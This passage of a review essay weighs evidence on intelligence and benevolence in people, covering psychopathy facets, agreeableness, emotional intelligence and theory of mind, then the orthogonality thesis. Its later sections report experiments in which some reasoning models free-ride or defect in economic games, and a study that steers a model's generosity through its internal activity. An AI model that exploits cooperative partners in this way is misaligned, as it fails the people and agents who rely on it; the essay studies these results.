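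Both hypotheses could be right about different people. The cleverest people might exploit others because they can get away with it, and the least able because they have few alternatives. People of average ability would then behave best, and a straight-line correlation could be zero. Michels looked for this pattern in the raw data on 966 people from seven psychopathy studies. A straight line explained 10.4% of the variation in IQ and a curve explained 11.2%, so there was little sign of a U-shape. Nobody has run a similar check on pooled data for Machiavellianism, the trait that the evil genius hypothesis fits best.

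In the same raw data, most of the seven studies had correlations of around −0.1, but the combined data had a correlation of −0.32. Michels suggests that each study covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship. Combining different groups can also create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose psychopathy and IQ are unrelated within a group of prisoners and within a group of patients, but the prisoners average one standard deviation higher in psychopathy and one lower in IQ. If the groups are the same size, combining them gives a correlation of −0.2. The estimate from more than 150 correlations is therefore a better guide than the one from the seven combined datasets.

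### What a total psychopathy score hides

The idea of the clever psychopath goes back to the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who described his patients in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* quotes his view that the psychopath is "usually more clever than the average person". Later researchers have doubted that his patients were typical.

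Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined 94 studies covering 46,784 people. They found a small negative correlation between cognitive ability and total psychopathy, then looked at psychopathy's four facets.

| Measure | What it covers | Correlation with ability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
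| Total psychopathy | All four facets | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| Interpersonal facet | Charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Affective facet | Callousness, lack of remorse and empathy | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.05 |
| Lifestyle facet | Impulsiveness, thrill-seeking | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| Antisocial facet | Early behaviour problems, crime | −0.12 | −0.33 to 0.10 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | A diagnosis based mainly on behaviour | −0.13 | −0.20 to −0.06 |

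Facets with opposite correlations can largely cancel out in a total. If a total adds up *n* facets with equal spread, and every pair of facets has a correlation of *c*, then

correlation of the total with ability = (sum of the facets' correlations with ability) / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*).

If *c* is 0.5, adding the interpersonal and affective facets gives (0.14 − 0.16)/√3, or about −0.01. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found 0.01 for that combined score. Adding all four facets gives −0.19/√10, or about −0.06, close to their figure of −0.07. A researcher who looked only at the combined score for charm and callousness would conclude that ability was unrelated to either.

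The positive correlation for the interpersonal facet is weak evidence for the evil genius hypothesis, because it rests on 11 correlations that vary widely and its interval reaches down to zero. When Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues looked at verbal and non-verbal ability separately, neither predicted the interpersonal facet. Michels found no relationship either.

Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, did not find the positive link they expected. They studied 292 men from a working-class area of London who had taken Raven's test and a vocabulary test at age eight. Raters scored them on a short version of the Psychopathy Checklist 40 years later. Boys with higher test scores became men who were slightly less callous and antisocial, but no more or less charming and manipulative. Adjusting for their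 fathers' occupations hardly changed these results.

The affective facet is the part of psychopathy closest to a lack of benevolence, and it correlates negatively with cognitive ability in both the meta-analysis and the London study. This is some of the most direct evidence that people with higher ability care slightly more about others. With a correlation of −0.16, a person above the median in ability has about a 45% chance of being more callous than the median person. Some of this small difference may arise because raters judge remorse partly by what people say about their feelings, so a prisoner who struggles to put his regret into words could seem colder than he is.

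Antisocial personality disorder is less informative about care because, as with violent convictions, foresight and self-control could explain its link with ability.

### Agreeableness

Low psychopathy doesn't guarantee kindness, since a person can feel remorse when she hurts someone and still do little for others. Psychologists usually measure kindness as part of agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. In *Personality and Intelligence* (2022), a large meta-analysis, Jeromy Anglim and colleagues found that the Big Five traits most closely related to ability were openness to new ideas and, much more weakly, neuroticism, a tendency to worry. Agreeableness was therefore related to ability very weakly, if at all.

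One common scheme divides agreeableness into compassion (concern for other people's feelings) and politeness (reluctance to be rude or pushy), which may relate to ability in different ways. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* reports that earlier researchers found ability to be negatively related to politeness but not to agreeableness as a whole. A low politeness score may reflect concern for others, as when a doctor argues with her hospital until it treats a neglected patient.

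The same paper compared members of Mensa, a society for people with very high intelligence test scores, with three other samples. The Mensa members were not generally more or less agreeable. In two of the three comparisons, they were slightly more critical of other people. People choose to join Mensa, so members may differ from equally clever people who haven't joined.

One small study found a clearer negative relationship. Colom and Shih Ma (2024) gave nine cognitive tests and a personality questionnaire to 299 Spanish university students for *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*. They found a correlation of −0.24 between general intelligence and an agreeableness factor. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but 83% of the students were women and their average age was 18.5, so the result may not apply to other people.

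Some psychologists add a sixth trait called honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and a reluctance to exploit others. Michels cites research in which honesty-humility was unrelated to cognitive ability, and other research suggesting that low honesty-humility is what the three dark traits have in common. If both findings are correct, they would help explain why the dark traits have so little connection with ability.

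### Emotional intelligence and manipulation

Manipulating people may depend more on reading them well than on solving matrix puzzles, and skill at reading others is central to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis.

Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions in oneself and others. Researchers measure it either with ability tests, which have questions with right and wrong answers, such as which emotion a face expresses, or with trait questionnaires, in which people rate themselves. Scores from the two methods correlate only weakly, at about 0.12 to 0.23.

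Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018) combined 38 studies in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*. People with higher emotional intelligence mostly scored lower on these traits, contrary to some researchers' warnings that emotionally intelligent people use their skill to exploit others.

| Trait | People | All measures | Ability tests | Trait questionnaires |
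|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 4,748 | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Psychopathy | 5,725 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| Narcissism | 5,297 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

These figures look larger than those for cognitive ability partly because Miao and colleagues corrected them for unreliable measurement. If both tests had a reliability of 0.75, a corrected correlation of −0.29 would mean an observed one of about −0.22, which is still much stronger than the correlation between Machiavellianism and cognitive ability. At that strength, a person above the median in emotional intelligence would have about a 43% chance of being above the median in Machiavellianism.

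Part of the relationship may come from how psychologists define emotional intelligence. Some definitions include empathy, in the sense of sharing another person's feelings. On a test based on such a definition, someone who is moved by a friend's grief scores higher than someone who recognises it but is unmoved, so a negative correlation with callousness is partly built into the test.

The results for psychopathy also depend heavily on which test researchers use. Miao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 with the Dirty Dozen, a 12-item questionnaire covering all three dark traits, but only −0.03 with the Psychopathy Checklist. Trained raters complete the checklist, so this difference is a reason to doubt that psychopathic people are generally poor at understanding emotions. It could also reflect differences between the people tested, since researchers mostly use the checklist in prisons.

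Machiavellianism has a similar problem. Miao and colleagues cite research in which Machiavellianism and psychopathy questionnaires had almost identical relationships with other traits. People who score high on Machiavellianism may therefore be more callous and impulsive than cool and calculating. Michels knows of no convincing evidence that high scorers plan their behaviour carefully.

Research on how well people read other people's minds has found similar results. O'Boyle and colleagues cite one study that found no link between Machiavellianism and theory of mind, and another, of children, that found a small negative link. People who approve of manipulation do not seem to be especially good at understanding those they want to manipulate. Those who do manipulate others may rely more on willingness than on skill. Michels doubts that they succeed particularly often, because there is little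 good evidence that people with dark traits get ahead.

### Theory of mind and kindness in children

Theory of mind develops quickly in early childhood, so researchers have often studied its relationship with kindness in children. In a typical test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks where the first doll will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" understands that the first doll has a false belief. Researchers compare the results with how much the child shares, helps or comforts others.

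Across 24 studies with 16,265 participants aged 2 to 19, children and teenagers with better theory of mind behaved more prosocially (*r* = 0.24, 95% interval 0.18 to 0.31). Empathy correlated more strongly with prosocial behaviour (*r* = 0.36, 95% interval 0.30 to 0.41) across 29 studies with 23,304 participants in the same age range. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies used different participants and measures, but it suggests that sharing or responding to another child's feelings matters more for kindness than working out what that child believes.

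Good mind-readers may help more often without caring more. Suppose a child helps only if she both notices that someone needs help and cares about it. Half of the children care, however good they are at mind-reading. Poor mind-readers notice 40% of the times someone needs help, so as a group they help 20% of the time. Good mind-readers notice 80%, so they help 40% of the time, twice as often.

Similar reasoning applies to deceit, because a child who wants to hide a broken vase will do better if she can work out what her mother already knows. Lee and Imuta (2021) combined research on this in *Lying and theory of mind* and found that children with better theory of mind also lied more. Some of these lies may be kind, such as pretending to like a disappointing present. But the finding makes it hard to treat theory of mind as a form of benevolence, since it helps children do whatever they already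 want.

### Bullies who understand their victims

In 1999, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham tested 193 children aged seven to ten on stories about what characters believed and felt, and used classmates' reports to identify each child's role in bullying. The ringleaders understood the stories better than their followers, the victims, and the children who defended the victims. These results challenged the view, once common among psychologists, that bullies are socially clumsy children who misread other people.

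Sutton and colleagues argued that a ringleader needs skill at reading others because he has to choose a victim whom others will not protect, find the insult that will hurt most and keep his followers on his side. The defenders' lower scores matter just as much to the question of benevolence, because these children took risks to help someone and were not the best at reading minds.

Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge objected that social competence also includes choosing good goals and foreseeing the results of one's actions. A boy who gets his way by humiliating a classmate may understand her well and still be incompetent in this sense. Sutton and colleagues replied that undesirable behaviour can be competent. The dispute is partly about how to define competence. If competence includes having kind goals, bullies are incompetent by definition, and researchers can no longer ask whether skilled children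 are kind.

Later evidence suggests that skilled ringleaders are not typical of bullies. Shakoor and colleagues (2012) followed 2,232 British twins and found that children with poorer theory of mind at age five were somewhat more likely to bully others at twelve. For children who bullied without also being victims, the link did not hold once the researchers accounted for factors such as IQ and family background. This group probably included both hot-tempered children who lash out and organised ringleaders, and averaging over them would hide the difference.

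Knowing what others feel is therefore different from caring about it. A hospice nurse and a man who swindles widows may be equally quick to notice that a woman is lonely. The nurse sits with her because he cares that she is lonely, while the swindler does so because lonely people are easier to cheat. Both men would get full marks on a test that measured only whether they could tell what she was feeling.

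### Dishonest answers and missing people

Most studies of Machiavellianism and narcissism rely on self-reports, and people who approve of deceit may not answer honestly. Clever people may also find it easier to see which answers look bad. If each extra standard deviation of ability led people to understate their Machiavellianism by a further 0.2 standard deviations, a true correlation of 0.2 between the two would disappear.

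There is no direct evidence of a distortion this large, and people have little reason to lie in an anonymous survey. The psychopathy research allows a partial check, because raters using the checklist also consult files such as criminal records, which are harder to fake than answers in an interview. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation with ability of −0.08 for the checklist and −0.05 for other measures, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dishonest questionnaire answers therefore probably do not explain the negative result for psychopathy. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend asking friends or colleagues to rate people's dark traits, which could provide a similar check for Machiavellianism.

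Narcissists tend to overrate their intelligence, so a study that asked people to estimate their own intelligence could find a positive correlation with narcissism, even though test scores are almost uncorrelated with it.

The narrow range of ability in student samples can make a correlation look much weaker than it is in the whole population. If ability and callousness had a correlation of −0.30 in the whole population, a sample with half the spread in ability scores would show a correlation of about −0.16. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Michels cites a study by Watts and colleagues that corrected for restricted range and found much the same results for psychopathy.

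Prison samples can bias the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy in either direction. Intelligent people rarely go to prison unless something else, such as psychopathy, draws them into crime, so intelligent prisoners may be unusually psychopathic even if intelligent people in general are not. But the most intelligent psychopaths may be missing from these samples because they avoid conviction. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found similar correlations in prisons and other institutions (−0.08) and in the community (−0.06), which suggests these biases are small or roughly cancel out.

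### Rare but able manipulators

A correlation near zero means able manipulators exist in roughly the numbers expected by chance. Suppose IQ and psychopathy follow a joint normal distribution. If they were unrelated, about 230 people in a million would have both an IQ above 130 and a psychopathy score in the top 1%. With Michels's correlation of −0.075, the number falls to about 140. A country with 10 million adults would still have about 1,400 such people.

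These people could do a disproportionate amount of damage. If 1,000 swindlers of ordinary ability cheated one person each, and ten very able ones ran investment frauds that cheated 500 people each, the able swindlers would make up about 1% of the group and account for about 83% of the victims. A correlation gives each swindler the same weight, however many people he has cheated.

Researchers have mostly studied whether dark traits and ability go together, and know much less about what happens when they do. An earlier version of the psychopathy meta-analysis, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), cites two studies that disagree. Muñoz and colleagues (2008) found that more intelligent psychopaths committed more violent offences, while Salekin and colleagues (2010) found no relationship between IQ and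 offending among psychopaths.

Studies of violence may also miss the kind of harm that requires intelligence. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* found no significant correlation between the interpersonal facet of psychopathy and any of the aggressive behaviours it measured. But the measure mainly captured aggression in the heat of the moment, which may be rare in charming people who plan their crimes. Earlier researchers had linked the interpersonal facet to violence used to get something.

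## Whether the findings extend to AI systems

The human evidence is relevant to two competing claims about minds in general. One is the orthogonality thesis, and the other is that care drives intelligence, so a system that cared about very little could hardly become very intelligent.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) holds that an agent could in principle combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which can serve any goal. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

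Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a very intelligent system whatever goal they chose.

An argument that intelligence forces certain motives on an agent would count against the orthogonality thesis. For example, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom replies that an agent could plan superbly and still be unable to grasp such truths. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. It would also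 count against the thesis if engineers kept trying to build capable systems with indifferent goals and the systems always became benevolent as their ability grew.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so an average cannot refute it. Even if every study had found that more intelligent people are kinder on average, some intelligent people would still be cruel. One highly intelligent psychopath is enough to refute the opposite claim, that high human intelligence guarantees concern for others. But one such example does not prove the orthogonality thesis, which covers goals that no human has had and levels of intelligence that no human has reached.

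### The claim that care drives intelligence

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues including the biologist Michael Levin, uses different definitions. It defines stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal one, care as "concern for stress relief", and intelligence as "the degree of capacity for identifying and ...".

"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" compares agents by the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium manages the sugar around it. A dog has wider concerns, but probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. A person can work for a future beyond her own death. In this framework, "care translates into intelligence" because an agent that starts treating the stress of others as its own problem takes on larger problems and needs more intelligence to solve them.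 The extreme case is the bodhisattva, who in Buddhist tradition vows to gain complete knowledge in order to help every sentient being.

Care in this sense is much broader than benevolence, since a bacterium has some, and so does a swindler who works hard to find victims. The conclusion about kindness therefore depends on a further claim, that concern for others enlarges an agent's goals more than selfish or hostile aims do. Doctor and colleagues consider two hard cases. The first is a conqueror who vows to subjugate everyone in the universe for his own pleasure. They argue that one person's wishes are limited and predictable compared with the endlessly varied needs of all beings. The second is Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants nothing for himself and tries only to stop others from awakening. They argue that he only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less measuring and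 changing than an open-ended effort to help.

The reply about Māra is weak because hostile aims can demand as much intelligence as kind ones. A warden who wants to keep every prisoner inside has to anticipate every escape plan, and the prisoners will keep inventing new ones. Manipulators and those who detect them are in a similar arms race.

Part of the proposal is true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. The empirical part is that agents become more intelligent as their concern for others widens. A correlation between ability and kindness in people would fit this claim, but it would fit equally well if ability led to kindness or if upbringing produced both. Better evidence would come from tracking the ability of people or systems after their concern had widened. The closest evidence so far is the finding that cognitive decline slowed when older Americans began helping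 others, although this has other possible explanations. The large brains of solitary octopuses are evidence against the claim.

### From people to other minds

Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains would have looked nearly identical. People inherit a capacity for attachment, spend a long childhood in the care of adults and depend on others all their lives. A correlation between cognitive ability and benevolence in humans may only reflect how ability affects creatures who already have the motives these conditions produce.

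In a simple model, the good an agent does for others equals *a* × *w*, where *a* is its ability, *w* is the weight it gives their welfare, and the two are independent. The average good done at a given level of ability is then *a* times the average *w*. If the average *w* among people is 0.2, those with an ability of 10 do 2 units of good on average and those with an ability of 20 do 4, even though they care no more. Among machines with an average *w* of zero, ability would make no difference to the average good done, and if the average *w* were negative, abler machines would do more harm on average. Ability can therefore predict kind behaviour among people even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

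The repeated games are an even weaker basis for predictions about AI. Ability seems to have made players play more precisely without making them care more about their partners, and cooperation benefited them because partners could retaliate. An AI system that did not need its partners, or that they could not harm, would lack this reason to cooperate.

Bostrom does describe a way self-interest could change an agent's goals. If nobody trusts an agent, it may miss out on good deals. It might then rewrite itself to value keeping its promises as an end in itself, provided others could check that it had done so. But it would need to do this only if it depended on deals with others.

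Patterns in human behavior are a reasonable first guess about how language models will behave. A forum post about Garett Jones's comparison of universities, *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, concludes that results from humans have no implications for AI or aliens, which do not share our motivations, but this is too strong for systems that learn from people. Bostrom himself thinks that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit the person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models are not copies of brains, but they learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, and that text is full of people keeping promises, explaining why they helped and condemning cheats. It also includes plenty of selfishness, and developers then train the models further, so the human findings are only a guess.

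### Reasoning models in 2025

The first tests did not support this guess. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a one-shot public goods game with four players and a doubled pot. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials, but in only 33% when it had to work through 15 intermediate steps first.

However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The extra steps could therefore change the model's aim as well as how much it thinks.

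Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials.

| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
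| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

These drops are far larger than any in the human experiments, where encouraging intuition over deliberation barely changed behaviour. But Claude's behaviour hardly changed in the two dilemmas, so reasoning does not always reduce cooperation. The reasoning models were also not especially selfish in the dictator game, where they gave 28 to 42%. The human average is 28%, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026).

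Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up only of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on. But when Proto and colleagues mixed people of different ability, cooperation rose among both higher and lower scorers. An important difference between the games is that the human players knew their match would probably continue, while the models knew only that future interactions were uncertain.

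In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and three other non-reasoning models contributed about 14 or 15. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

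All the reasoning models in this experiment came from OpenAI, so the result may not apply to reasoning in general. One of them, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest of its three reasoning settings to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. At the highest setting it earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, probably because its copies punished one another so much.

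Some reasoning models from other developers favoured the group. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) describes a simulation in which 225 copies of a model chose where to live among nine neighbourhoods. Residents were most satisfied when their neighbourhood was half full, but minded crowding less than emptiness. A resident who moved from a neighbourhood of 20 people to one of 30 would gain 0.08 units of satisfaction, while everyone else would lose 1.36 in total. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini tended to make selfish moves, while DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently put the group first, even when this left them worse off.

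DeepSeek-R1 had never cooperated in Li and Shirado's two dilemmas. One likely reason it behaved differently in the neighbourhood simulation is that each resident there was instructed to consider both its own satisfaction and everyone's. A single game is therefore a poor guide to how selfish a model is.

### Differences between developers and generations

All these models are now out of date. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, including several newer ones, on 38 games. The models performed fairly similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning. In ten cooperation games, however, their average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

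Models with similar strategic skill behaved very differently towards their partners, as the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect. This is also evidence against the idea that intelligence requires concern for others, but not against Doctor and colleagues' definition of Care, because that definition covers any goal.

Reasoning made little difference this time. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. One reason may be that most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, while Li and Shirado's comparison used one-shot dilemmas.

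Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation, but supports this only with averages and ranges. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in their cooperation rates, but seven arbitrary groups would account for about 25% by chance. The nine frontier models averaged 55% cooperation, and the other 16, which were mostly smaller, averaged 30%. Dividing the models into these two groups accounts for 36% of the variance, compared with 4% by chance, so size may matter as much as the developer. However, the comparison between the two groups is not entirely fair, because the frontier models played only against scripted opponents, while the others also played one another and met many defectors.

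GPT-4.1 Mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano offer a cleaner test because they came from the same developer and generation and faced the same range of opponents. After an opponent cooperated, Mini cooperated 63% of the time and Nano 35%. For GPT-5 Mini and Nano, the figures were 11% and 2%. The larger model cooperated more in both pairs, which resembles the human finding that players with higher cognitive ability are better at keeping cooperation going.

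Changes between generations do not fit this pattern. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. If greater ability has a general effect on cooperation, other changes in how developers build and train models can outweigh it. Results from one generation are therefore a poor basis for predicting cooperation in the next.

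The last round of a game with a known end is a better test of kindness than average cooperation across all rounds, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in Affonso's final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten.

In an October 2026 experiment, models from about the same generation had similar average cooperation rates but behaved differently in the last round. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had three models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54% and Gemini 3 in 52%. On average, they cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with partners who used an extortion strategy. In the last round with a generous partner,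 Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not if the partner had a bad one.

### What games can show about a model's motives

Even cooperation in the last round is weak evidence of benevolence in a language model. A person who gives money away can no longer spend it, but a model has no obvious use for its points, so giving them up may not be a sacrifice. The model may also cooperate only because it does not infer that the last round is different, and Affonso could not rule this out.

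Developers also train models by rewarding answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of fairness. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training explains why its models cooperate and mention fairness so often, but this experiment could not identify the cause. Even if cooperation that comes from training is dependable, it would be evidence of what the developer rewarded rather than of an effect of intelligence.

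The models' training data also includes descriptions of these games. Bin Tareaf changed the rules for 12 models that anyone can download, to test whether they were responding to the payoffs or repeating familiar results. In the usual ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. Bin Tareaf instead guaranteed the second player 40 points for rejecting, so a player who wanted the most points should have rejected any offer below 40.

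Only the model with special training in reasoning did this reliably. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it was copying the human tendency to refuse offers below about a third of the total. Three of ten models also defected in the last round of a dilemma that gave them no reason to. They may have learned from descriptions of such games that players defect at the end.

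Trivial changes also had large effects. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Cooperation that depends so much on the order of the options is weak evidence of kindness.

These were mostly small models, and newer ones seem to understand the payoffs better. de Melo and colleagues also used a game in which cooperating is always the player's best choice. Older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 always did. Affonso randomised the order and labels of the options, so order and label effects cannot explain the differences between developers. But even a model that understands the game perfectly could cooperate for any of several reasons.

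Researchers can learn more by intervening inside a model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that gave away 46% of the money in the dictator game. Changing one word in the instructions from "generous" to "selfish" lowered its giving from 49% to 22%. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that differed between the two versions, then strengthened or weakened them.

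The intervention also worked in games the researchers had not used to find the patterns. In a trust game, a player sends money to a partner who may return some of it. The model normally sent 16% of its money, but it sent 43% when the researchers pushed its activity in the generous direction and 3% when they pushed it the other way. Its answers to three cognitive reflection puzzles hardly changed.

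Researchers could therefore change this small model's generosity without affecting at least some of its reasoning, as the orthogonality thesis suggests should be possible. But three puzzles are a limited test of reasoning, and the patterns may have little to do with concern for the recipient. Many of these patterns were linked to words such as "split", "equal", "zero" and "minimal", so the researchers may have altered a rule for dividing money.
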